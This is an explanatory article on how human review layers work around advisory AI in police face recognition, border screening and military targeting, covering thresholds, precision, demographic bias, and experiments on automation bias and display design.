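# Advisory AI in surveillance and targeting: how human decision layers are designed and verified

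## What it means for a system to advise rather than decide

An advisory system is a computer system that gives a person a signal to assess, and the signal has no consequence until that person acts. Police forces use advisory systems to pick out wanted faces in a crowd, border agencies use them to choose which air passengers to examine more closely, and armed forces use them to draw up lists of things and people to attack. The military term is decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action without applying force itself. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes three jobs that such software can do, singly or together: describe (filter and flag information), predict (forecast where enemy troops will move) and recommend (nominate a target).

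The human decision layer consists of the people, screens, rules and records that a system's output has to pass through before it leads to action. The layer may be one officer comparing two photographs, or a chain of analysts, lawyers and commanders. Formally, a system is advisory because this layer exists. But if people follow the output regularly enough, or with little enough checking, it is decisive in practice.

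### The path of one alert

Live face recognition at British ports is a good example because the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has published the steps. Its immigration officers work with police under the ministry's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026).

People make the first decisions before any camera runs. Staff compile a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they want to find. At the ports, it may hold only people under a deportation order, people facing charges for an immigration-related crime, and people wanted on a court warrant for such a crime. An authorising officer approves the criteria for the list, the place and the hours, and confirms the threshold, the score above which the software shows a match to an operator. At the ports, the threshold must be above 0.64.

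The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* describes a process in which a camera captures passing faces, and software detects each face and converts its features into a string of numbers called a biometric template. The software compares that template with those from the watchlist and scores how similar each pair of faces is. Nearly everyone scores below the threshold, and the software deletes their templates immediately, without any officer looking at them. A score above the threshold produces an alert. Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), which covers railway stations, the operator then sees the face from the camera and the watchlist photograph.

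From here on, people can stop the process at several points. At the ports, a police officer compares the two images first. If they seem to match, an immigration officer checks them again. If that officer agrees, a second immigration officer receives a description of the passenger, approaches them, establishes their identity, nationality and legal status, and decides what action to take, if any. A paper published by the UK Parliament lists the judgements in logical order: whether the alert is reasonable, whether to speak to the person, and only then whether to take action.

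The Home Office says that an alert must not automatically lead to a stop, and that the officer making the stop must personally be satisfied of the match. Its arrangement for ports does not fit this rule well, because the hand-over instruction provides for a description of the passenger but does not mention the two images. The officer making the stop may therefore rely on colleagues to compare them. The operator must log every alert, and the log should include the assessment, the decision whether to engage and the outcome.

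### Three uses

Police use face recognition in two main ways. In live use, officers near a camera receive an alert and decide whether to speak to the person. In retrospective use, police search after a crime with an image of an unknown person from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. According to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government guide, the software compares that face with custody photographs in the Police National Database and returns a ranked list of the most similar images, called a candidate list. A trained operator decides whether any of the images is a match and passes any match to an investigating officer for further checks. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that British forces make more than 300,000 such searches a year.

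Air passenger screening uses records instead of faces. US Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the Automated Targeting System. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) describes how the system uses risk scenarios to compare information on travellers and cargo with law-enforcement and intelligence data. The system flags people as warranting additional screening, and a border officer acts on the flag. When a member of the public objected in 2010 that algorithms cannot make accurate security judgements, DHS replied that any legal action results from a trained officer's own examination of the person or cargo and from additional evidence. That reply treats only legal action as a consequence, but a traveller taken aside and questioned for an hour might consider the questioning a consequence too.

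The third use is nominating military targets. The Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, grew out of a 2017 project to label drone footage. According to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian account of reporting by Reuters, it analyses data from satellites, drones, radar and other sensors, identifies enemy vehicles, buildings and weapons stores, and can show targets as heat maps. Palantir says that people select and approve the targets. Israel has used two systems in Gaza, the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel recommends targets, largely buildings and other structures, to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender is a database that at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli military rejects that description. It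 says it has no system that identifies militants, only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must verify each target independently. How long officers spent on each name is also disputed.

### Errors of the system and errors of the reviewer

Suppose ten people on a watchlist walk past a camera in a large crowd. The software raises twelve alerts, of which nine are correct and three flag people who are not on the list. It misses one person who is. Recall is the share of the true cases present that the system flags, here nine in ten, or 90%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here nine in twelve, or 75%. Raising the alert threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall.

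The officers can add errors of their own. Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, and it takes two forms. In the first, an officer follows wrong advice, for example by stopping one of the three strangers because the screen flagged them, without properly comparing the faces. In the second, an officer misses what the system did not flag, for example by letting the tenth man go because no alert came, despite remembering his face from the morning briefing. The second form is harder to catch afterwards because a log of alerts has no entry for an alert that never came. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting correct automated advice, as when an officer dismisses one of the nine true alerts because yesterday's was wrong.

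A single mistake does not prove automation bias or algorithm aversion, because both are patterns of reliance that show up only over many cases. Two strangers can look very alike, and an officer who studies both images and still mistakes them for the same person has made an ordinary error.

The reviewers also change precision and recall. Suppose they reject two of the three wrong alerts and one of the nine correct ones. They then act on nine alerts, eight of them correct. Precision for the system and reviewers together rises to 89%, while recall falls to 80%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs stopping the wrong person against letting a wanted person escape.

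### A scale of influence

Advice shades into decision by degrees. Five levels cover most designs.

| Level | What the system does | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts | Puts all items in order | Nothing happens | A list of every known site, ranked by priority |
| Filters | Shows some items and withholds the rest | Nothing happens | A live face-recognition alert |
| Recommends | Puts forward one option | Nothing happens | A target that the Gospel proposes to an analyst |
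| Acts unless stopped | Starts the action and leaves a chance to cancel | The action goes ahead | A weapon that engages by itself while an operator holds an override |
| Acts alone | Acts with nobody in a position to intervene | The action goes ahead | A landmine |

A system formally stops being advisory between the third level and the fourth, where the default changes. The same equipment can operate at levels above or below that point, and Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, while in auto-fire mode the system engages it independently of the operator. A change in a setting, rule of engagement or order can therefore move a system along the scale without any change to its software.

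The levels describe who acts last, but a system low on the scale can still determine the result by filtering what people see. When an action requires both a flag from the system and approval from a person, the person can reject flagged actions but cannot add any that the system left out. If the reviewer approves everything, the actions taken are exactly those the system flagged. Suppose software ranks 200 possible targets and shows an analyst the top five. The analyst can choose freely among those five but has no say over the other 195. If the sixth target was the only one far from any homes, the analyst cannot choose it, however careful the review.

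Software can filter the evidence about a case as well as the cases. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, follows a fictional man from first alert to strike. His phone enters an area under watch. Software translates a text message from it, and the analyst cannot check the translation. A scoring system then rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy at seven out of ten, and it classes everyone at seven or above as a member. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating, skips part of the evidence and confirms. Critics of these systems invented the story, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. It shows how an analyst can hold a real veto while software selects the man, the translation and the evidence the analyst has to judge by.

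The human decision still matters when a system filters what the person sees. Staff officers chose what reached a commander's desk long before computers did, and no constable can memorize London's watchlist of about 17,000 people. An officer with a veto can reject a false alert and spare a stranger a stop, but can't correct the filter's mistake when it fails to show them a case.

### Two starting positions and two questions

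Police forces and armed forces say that these tools leave judgement to people and improve it. British Transport Police promise that no officer will act on an alert alone and that the officer retains full control. The case for improvement rests on the volume of data. *Police use of facial recognition* estimates that finding a suspect by traditional methods might take two weeks or more, and face recognition can cut that to hours or even minutes. In war, sensors produce more data than analysts can read. Blanchard and Bruun say decision support aims to make human decisions faster, better and more consistent, and to free people for higher-order thinking. HMICFRS, the independent police inspectorate for England and Wales, accepts part of this. Its report *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls retrospective search a valuable and proportionate tool where forces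 use it appropriately.

Critics reply that approval becomes a formality. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it" and produce recommendations that people can hardly verify under time pressure. The Washington Post, as quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), credited AI in part for the 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours of the attack. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target. In policing, HMICFRS found that some less experienced investigators did not always understand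 that a potential match needs corroboration. The campaign group Big Brother Watch concludes that officers are treating a probability score as evidence.

Officials often cite rules about who must approve a recommendation, while critics cite what approvers do. An officer can have the final decision under the rules and still accept every recommendation. But an unbroken record of acceptance could also mean that the targets were good, because a reviewer who checks everything and finds no fault leaves the same record as one who checks nothing.

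The first of two questions to ask of any advisory system is whether the person's judgement changes what happens. To test this, we can suppose that the system's outputs stay the same but the reviewer approves every one. If officers would still stop the same people, or pilots strike the same targets, the reviewer made no difference to those cases. In the watchlist example, the officers changed the result of three of the twelve alerts, twice for the better and once for the worse.

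The second question is whether an outsider can establish that the judgement makes this difference. Published figures are often not enough to show this. In The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police reports 10 false alerts, none leading to an arrest, among more than 3 million faces in a year. That false alert rate is very low, but the rate, as the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) defines it, includes both the false alerts that an officer rejects at the screen and those discovered only after a stop. It would be the same whether officers rejected all ten at the screen or stopped ten people by mistake. The College has a separate name for each kind, so a force that published both counts would give outsiders some first evidence of what its officers add.

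Outcome evidence from war, such as counts of strikes and civilian deaths, is even coarser. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. This finding counts against the claim that AI improves targeting, but it doesn't show what reviewers did with individual recommendations. To learn that, an outsider needs design evidence: the code, settings, logs and test results of the system and its review step.

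## How scores become alerts and ranked lists

A model scores every case, and a selection rule picks the few an operator will see. Police forces and ministries set that rule, and their choice largely determines how many wrong faces the operator has to review.

### From an image or a record to a score

Face recognition software makes its templates with a neural network, a program that has learned from large numbers of labelled photographs. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. The score measures how similar two templates are.

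A high score means that the software rates two faces as similar, but they may still belong to different people. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, describes a test of the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins. Comparing one twin with the other produced scores in the usual range for two photographs of one person, although the software never mistook either twin for the other.

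The chance that two faces match depends on the score, on how many strangers the software searched through, and on whether the right person was in the set it searched. A score of 0.64 therefore doesn't mean a 64% chance of a match.

A model that scores records uses facts such as a route, a payment or a contact. The simplest kind assigns points to each fact and adds them up. A hypothetical screening model might give a traveller three points for paying cash and two for an unusual route. Analysts can set the points themselves, or software can derive them from past cases. Officers can usually check a face recognition alert by finding out who the person is. A score for likely smuggling or likely membership of an armed group is harder to check, because the truth may never emerge about someone nobody searches or questions.

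### Thresholds and ranked lists

A system can select items by score in two basic ways. It can show every item that scores above a threshold, so the operator may see many items or none. Alternatively, it can show a fixed-length list of the top few, however low they score.

Suppose the three highest scores in a face search are 0.93, 0.66 and 0.64 for one suspect and 0.67, 0.65 and 0.64 for another. A rule that returns the top three shows three faces for each suspect. A threshold of 0.80 shows one face for the first suspect and none for the second.

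Live face recognition uses a score threshold. Retrospective searches can use a fixed-length list, a threshold or both, because the software has a separate setting for each. London's Metropolitan Police uses both in a trial of handheld devices that began in November 2026. According to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*, the officer sees only the highest-ranked match, and only if it scores above the threshold.

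Without a threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns a full list of other people. They look plausible because the software has chosen the most similar faces from a very large number. The National Physical Laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 police custody photographs and found that most candidates shared the sex and ethnic group of the person in the search image.

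The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was in the database. With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of them. This near-perfect result applies only to searches for people who are in the database. If half of the people police looked for had never been in custody, and so had no picture in the database, the same software would rank the wrong person first in about half of all searches.

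The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people not in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, only 2.7% of these returned anyone. Searches for people in the database still found them 99.0% of the time. A threshold can therefore remove most of the misleading lists, at least with good photographs.

The number of strangers a search returns also depends on the size of the database. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, roughly a hundred times as many as the test used. With a similar mix of faces, an average search at the same threshold would return about a hundred times as many strangers. The real number depends on whose faces the database holds and on the quality of the search images, so the laboratory's percentages don't apply directly to police work.

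### Why precision depends on the place

Precision follows from three quantities. Let *s* be the share of passing faces that belong to people on the watchlist, *r* the recall, and *f* the false positive rate, meaning the share of everyone else who sets off an alert. Among *N* faces, *sN* belong to people on the list, and they produce *rsN* correct alerts. The other (1 − *s*)*N* faces produce *f*(1 − *s*)*N* false ones. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives

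$$\text{precision} = \frac{rs}{rs + f(1-s)}$$

Suppose a system has a recall of 90% and raises a false alert for one in 100,000 people who are not on the watchlist. In a town centre where 100 of every 100,000 passers-by are on the list, it produces about 90 correct alerts for each false one, a precision of 99%. In a place where only one passer-by in a million is on the list, the same system produces, on average, 0.9 correct alerts and 10 false ones per million faces, and precision falls to 8%.

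The same relation is easier to read as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{correct alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{r}{f} \times \frac{s}{1-s}$$

A laboratory can estimate the first factor, which depends mainly on the software, the threshold and the cameras. The second depends on who is on the watchlist and who walks past, which no laboratory can measure in advance. A vendor therefore can't promise a precision that will hold everywhere.

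The share of faces that trigger an alert varies a good deal, even within one force. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists two January deployments with watchlists of just over 9,000 people. In the city centre, the cameras raised 8 alerts from 7,397 faces, about one in 900. At the airport, they raised 2 from 12,113, about one in 6,000, and none the next day. The force recorded all ten alerts as true.

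### London, Western Australia and the railways

Police forces usually publish false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. An officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false, which can be a very different figure.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 99.5% |
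| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 96.9% |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 0% |

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the London face count and false alerts, and POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the total number of alerts. The Australian figures are the final ones in the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The railway figures come from information that Liberty Investigates obtained and Biometric Update reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

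Police forces prefer to measure false alerts per face scanned. By that measure, the railway trial did slightly better than London, even though its only alert was wrong. One false alert is too few to show a real difference between them, but it does show that a tiny rate per face is little help in deciding whether to believe an alert.

The Met used cameras fixed to lampposts in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* gives almost half a million faces scanned and one false alert, nearly the same figures as on the railways. But the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests. If each followed a correct alert, precision in Croydon was above 99%.

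The watchlists and the crowds are more likely to explain that gap than the software, since the Met and British Transport Police both use NeoFace, from the Japanese company NEC. In *Can police facial recognition regulation bring meaningful reform to biometric surveillance?*, Sampson similarly thinks the low number of alerts in the Australian trial reflects the watchlists more than the technology. Sampson, a former surveillance camera commissioner, is now a director of Facewatch, which sells face recognition to shops.

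Low recall is another possible cause. The cameras may have missed people on the list, or almost none of the half a million railway passengers may have been on it. The published counts can't show which happened, because a face that scores below the threshold produces no alert.

Small numbers also make precision unstable. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* gives earlier Australian figures of 8 wrong alerts out of 209, or 3.8%. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves one wrong alert among the last 83. In the Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition deployment record 2026* (2026), one of the nine alerts in Croydon on 9 January was false. That is 11% of the day's alerts, but the record gives the false alert rate as 0.01% because the denominator is the 7,720 faces.

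The Met also said that after its ten false alerts, officers spoke to six of the people, each for less than five minutes, and did not stop the other four. Officers may have looked at the screen and rejected those four matches, but the count would be the same if they had lost the people in the crowd.

### The threshold as a policy choice

The laboratory's results for the Police National Database software show the trade-off in setting a threshold. Recall is the share of searches for people in the database that found them. The last three columns give the share of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one other person.

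| Threshold | Recall | Strangers returned, all searches | Searches for Black women | Searches for white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

Each further reduction in the threshold adds fewer correct matches and more false ones. In 1,000 hypothetical searches, half of them for people in the database, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 would find about 8 more of the right people and add about 12 searches that return only strangers. Lowering it again to 0.75 would find 2 or 3 more people and add 52 such searches.

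A single threshold also produces very different false match rates for different groups. At 0.80, searches for people who were not in the database returned a stranger 5.5% of the time when the person was Black, 4.0% when Asian and 0.04% when white. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so most of the false matches for Black people came from searches for women. Searches for people under 42 also produced far more false matches than searches for older people.

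At a threshold of 0.90, the false matches disappeared, but miss rates became unequal across racial groups. The software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. A false match can draw an innocent person in the database into an investigation, while a miss may leave a victim's case unsolved.

The laboratory also estimated who the strangers would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. White men would account for about 69% of the searches, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 29% of the strangers at the top of the list. Black women would account for 1% of the searches and 9% of those strangers. With no threshold, white men would make up 47% of the strangers and Black women 4%. The threshold reduces false matches for every group, but at 0.70 the remaining ones are spread more unequally across groups.

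British police chiefs have faced this choice. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the increase, but Biometric Update, summarising the police inspectorate's 2026 report, says that the council told chief constables of the increase in November 2024 and lowered the setting again later that month.

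The forces' complaint has some merit, since they probably lost some correct matches in the drop from 56% to 14%. That drop is far larger than the laboratory results would suggest. In the laboratory, recall fell only from 99.0% to 91.9% between 0.80 and 0.90. One likely reason for the difference is that the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while a blurred CCTV image of the right person may score much lower. Another is that many of the lost matches were of the wrong person, which the change was meant to remove. The two percentages don't separate correct matches from wrong ones, so they don't measure how much useful information the forces lost.

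Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) points out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both assess every potential match, and argues that this human review reduces the risk of investigating the wrong person. The laboratory left operators out of its evaluation, so its results can't show whether the operators' review removes the imbalance.

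The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use, but the *Summary* states that, at the operational setting, the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's results, this rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If the current threshold is in that range, then under test conditions about one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database would return someone else, or more if the threshold is below 0.80.

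### Comparing thresholds for live cameras

The Met used a minimum threshold of 0.6 for live face recognition until July 2024 and has used 0.64 since, according to the force's annual report, as quoted in Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. POST attributes the 2024–25 results to a threshold of 0.6. If the annual report is right, London's 10 false alerts came from the stricter 0.64 setting and don't show how 0.6 performs.

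Both numbers relate to a laboratory test of NEC's software reported in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). In *Security Matters*, Sims quotes the Met as saying that the software correctly matched 89% of people at a threshold of 0.6, which means it missed about one in nine. Raising the threshold to 0.64 can't improve the match rate and may lower it, but it should reduce false alerts. The laboratory recommends 0.64 for operational use.

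BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in London were Black. The Met replies that the sample is very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, and says that at its settings the system is balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender. The probability of such a result arising by chance depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of the crowd had been Black and the software had been equally likely to falsely flag anyone, eight or more of the ten would have been Black only about 5% of the time, and less often if the Black share of the crowd had been smaller.

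Forces can change these settings without asking a court. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and its policy allows a lower threshold only if the application gives a full rationale. Essex Police set its threshold at 55, but this can't be compared directly with 0.64 because Essex used software from another company, Corsight AI, which has its own scale.

Each company trains its own network and chooses how to turn the distance between templates into a score. NEC's 0.64 and Cognitec's 0.80 therefore don't show which system is stricter. To compare the systems, a tester has to run both on the same images and database, set each threshold so that the false positive rates are equal, and see which system has the higher recall.

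A new version of the same company's software can also need a new threshold. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the Police National Database uses version 5.5, while Cognitec now sells version 5.9, which has a different algorithm and, according to the company, much less bias. The Home Office is switching to another supplier, Idemia. Police forces should be able to use Idemia's algorithm in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The police chiefs will then have to choose a new threshold on a new scale.

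## How the display shapes the operator's judgement

The threshold and the length of the list determine which faces an operator sees. The screen's designer then decides how many candidates to show and in what order, whether to add a score or a verdict, when operators record their own opinion, and how much work each answer takes. These choices don't change the software's accuracy, but experiments have found that some of them change what people conclude from the same pictures.

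### The length and order of a candidate list

Matching photographs of strangers is difficult even without software. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that people get 20% to 30% of pairs wrong in standard laboratory tests. Matching against a candidate list is harder still, because the strangers in it are lookalikes.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how well people check the lists of possible matches that face recognition software produces. The Australian Passport Office uses this software to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. For each applicant, the researchers had the software pick the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photographs. They put an older photograph of the applicant into half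 of the lists and gave people 18 seconds to find it or say that it was absent. Passport officers who checked such lists daily were right 48.1% of the time, untrained people 47.6%, and seven specialist examiners 69.1%. Officers with more years in the job did no better than newer ones.

Answering "absent" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers scored, but would have identified nobody. The examiners did better mainly because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was in the list, the examiners were about as likely as everyone else to say that nobody matched.

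Fraud is also much rarer among real passport applications than in this test. White and colleagues cite an estimate of one fraudulent application in 400, and warn that people may miss more matches when matches are rare. A follow-up, *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, used the same kind of task to examine which staff should review the lists and how to select them.

A shorter candidate list might help, because earlier research cited in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) found that longer lists made people less accurate. But a screen that shows only the top candidate, as in the Metropolitan Police's handheld trial, hides the right person whenever the software ranks them second. This is rare with clear photographs but could be more common with blurred images from shop cameras.

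Showing several candidates has a different drawback, because it can lead the operator to ask which of them is the person instead of whether any of them is. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 American adults a photograph of a criminal and three candidates, none of whom was the right man. In one task 74% picked somebody anyway, and in another 57% did. A police line-up has some protection against this, since most of the people in it are known to be innocent and picking one of them is plainly a mistake. Every face in a candidate list is a possible suspect, so a wrong choice can't be detected this way.

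The order of the list also affects the operator's judgement, although the best evidence comes from fingerprints. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. White's team placed the eight passport photographs in random positions, so their experiment didn't test whether ranking affects face matching.

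Some fingerprint examiners have proposed shuffling the list of candidate matches and removing the scores. This would stop an examiner from favouring the top result just because of its position, but it would also discard the useful information in the ranking.

### A score or a verdict beside the face

The evidence on displaying a score is mixed. In one of Stewart and Kukucka's tasks, each candidate had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the candidate with 98 as more similar to the criminal (4.2 on average) than the one with 90 (3.6) or 84 (3.2). But when they had to name the criminal, they chose the three about equally often. The highest score always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of position.

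Information about a candidate's past had a stronger effect on the final choice than the score did. In the other task, the researchers randomly described one man as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the coast guard. Among participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, 26% the man said to have been in prison, and 23% the coast guard veteran. The comparison between scores and biographies is tentative because the two tasks used different faces and most participants did badly when tested on what they had read. Still, if a police force hides the score but continues to display criminal records, it may be removing the weaker influence and leaving the stronger one in place.

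Other displays give a verdict instead of a number. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge pairs of faces. Some saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels carried no information.

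| Label on the screen | Different people judged to be the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers remained about as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but the labels changed how much similarity they required before saying "same". In effect, each reviewer has their own threshold, and a displayed verdict shifts it. A police force could set a strict threshold in its software but make its officers less strict by displaying the word "match".

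Howard and colleagues also found that computer and human labels had almost the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than said they distrusted a computer's. Renaming the source may therefore do little to reduce its influence.

This experiment partly repeated one by Fysh and Bindemann, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), in which people followed on-screen labels even when told to ignore them. Later work has mostly confirmed the effect and examined when it grows. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the algorithm influenced people more when masks made the faces harder to compare. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, the software helped people catch rare mismatches but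 could also bias them.

### The West Point experiment

Military evidence is much more limited. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age who had attended university. The civilians came from an earlier survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024).

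Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. They gave an answer in each round, and in most rounds they then received advice from what the survey called a team member. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In rounds without advice, the first answer stood.

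The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those a participant could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

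The 3.9% and 9.0% look reassuringly low partly because Kahn and colleagues included in the denominators rounds in which the advice was right, when nobody could make this mistake. About half of the advice was wrong, so counting only rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the percentages. The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the difference between the groups while adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and complete data, so it gives higher rates, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets' rate is less than half the civilians' in both calculations.

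The third row of the table, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, is harder to interpret. They conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. But they counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as rejecting it, and participants whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch. The count seems to include these people. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds between them. They received AI advice in about 44% of all rounds, and 44% of 1,180 is about 519, very close to the 516 in the table. The total would have been much smaller if the researchers had kept only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Many of the 229 "rejections" were therefore probably cases of agreement, and the rejection rates of 44% and 45% are a poor measure of how often people distrust good advice.

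The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to whether the aid had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the screen described the aid as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians switched about equally often in both cases. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the contrast between the groups is more informative than the exact percentages. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group, much as Howard's team had found with faces.

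In the full survey of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found that participants followed a tested aid more often, but for AI advice the difference was under two percentage points. Experience with AI mattered more. People with almost no AI background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Some familiarity seems to make people more willing to rely on AI, while a lot of it seems to make them more careful.

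Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may explain the cadets' better results, but accept that they can't prove it. Their regression gives the idea limited support, since a participant's measured AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Skill at the task could also explain the results. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone close to guessing has a good reason to follow an aid that the screen describes as well tested. The regression adjusts for practice scores and still finds a gap between the groups, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

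The study also has limits as evidence about war. The participants answered a survey, which took the cadets about 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on the answers. The cadets were students rather than serving officers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become widely familiar. The experiment could not show whether a cadet would overlook an enemy aircraft that the system had failed to flag.

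### Judging before seeing the advice

Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before receiving advice. Designers often suggest this order as a remedy, because people who have already formed an opinion can compare it with the machine's advice. The experiment had no comparison group of cadets or civilians who saw the advice first, so the results don't show how much answering first helped.

The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues has the same gap but shows in more detail what happens after the first answer. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. Participants first judged each pair without help, then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

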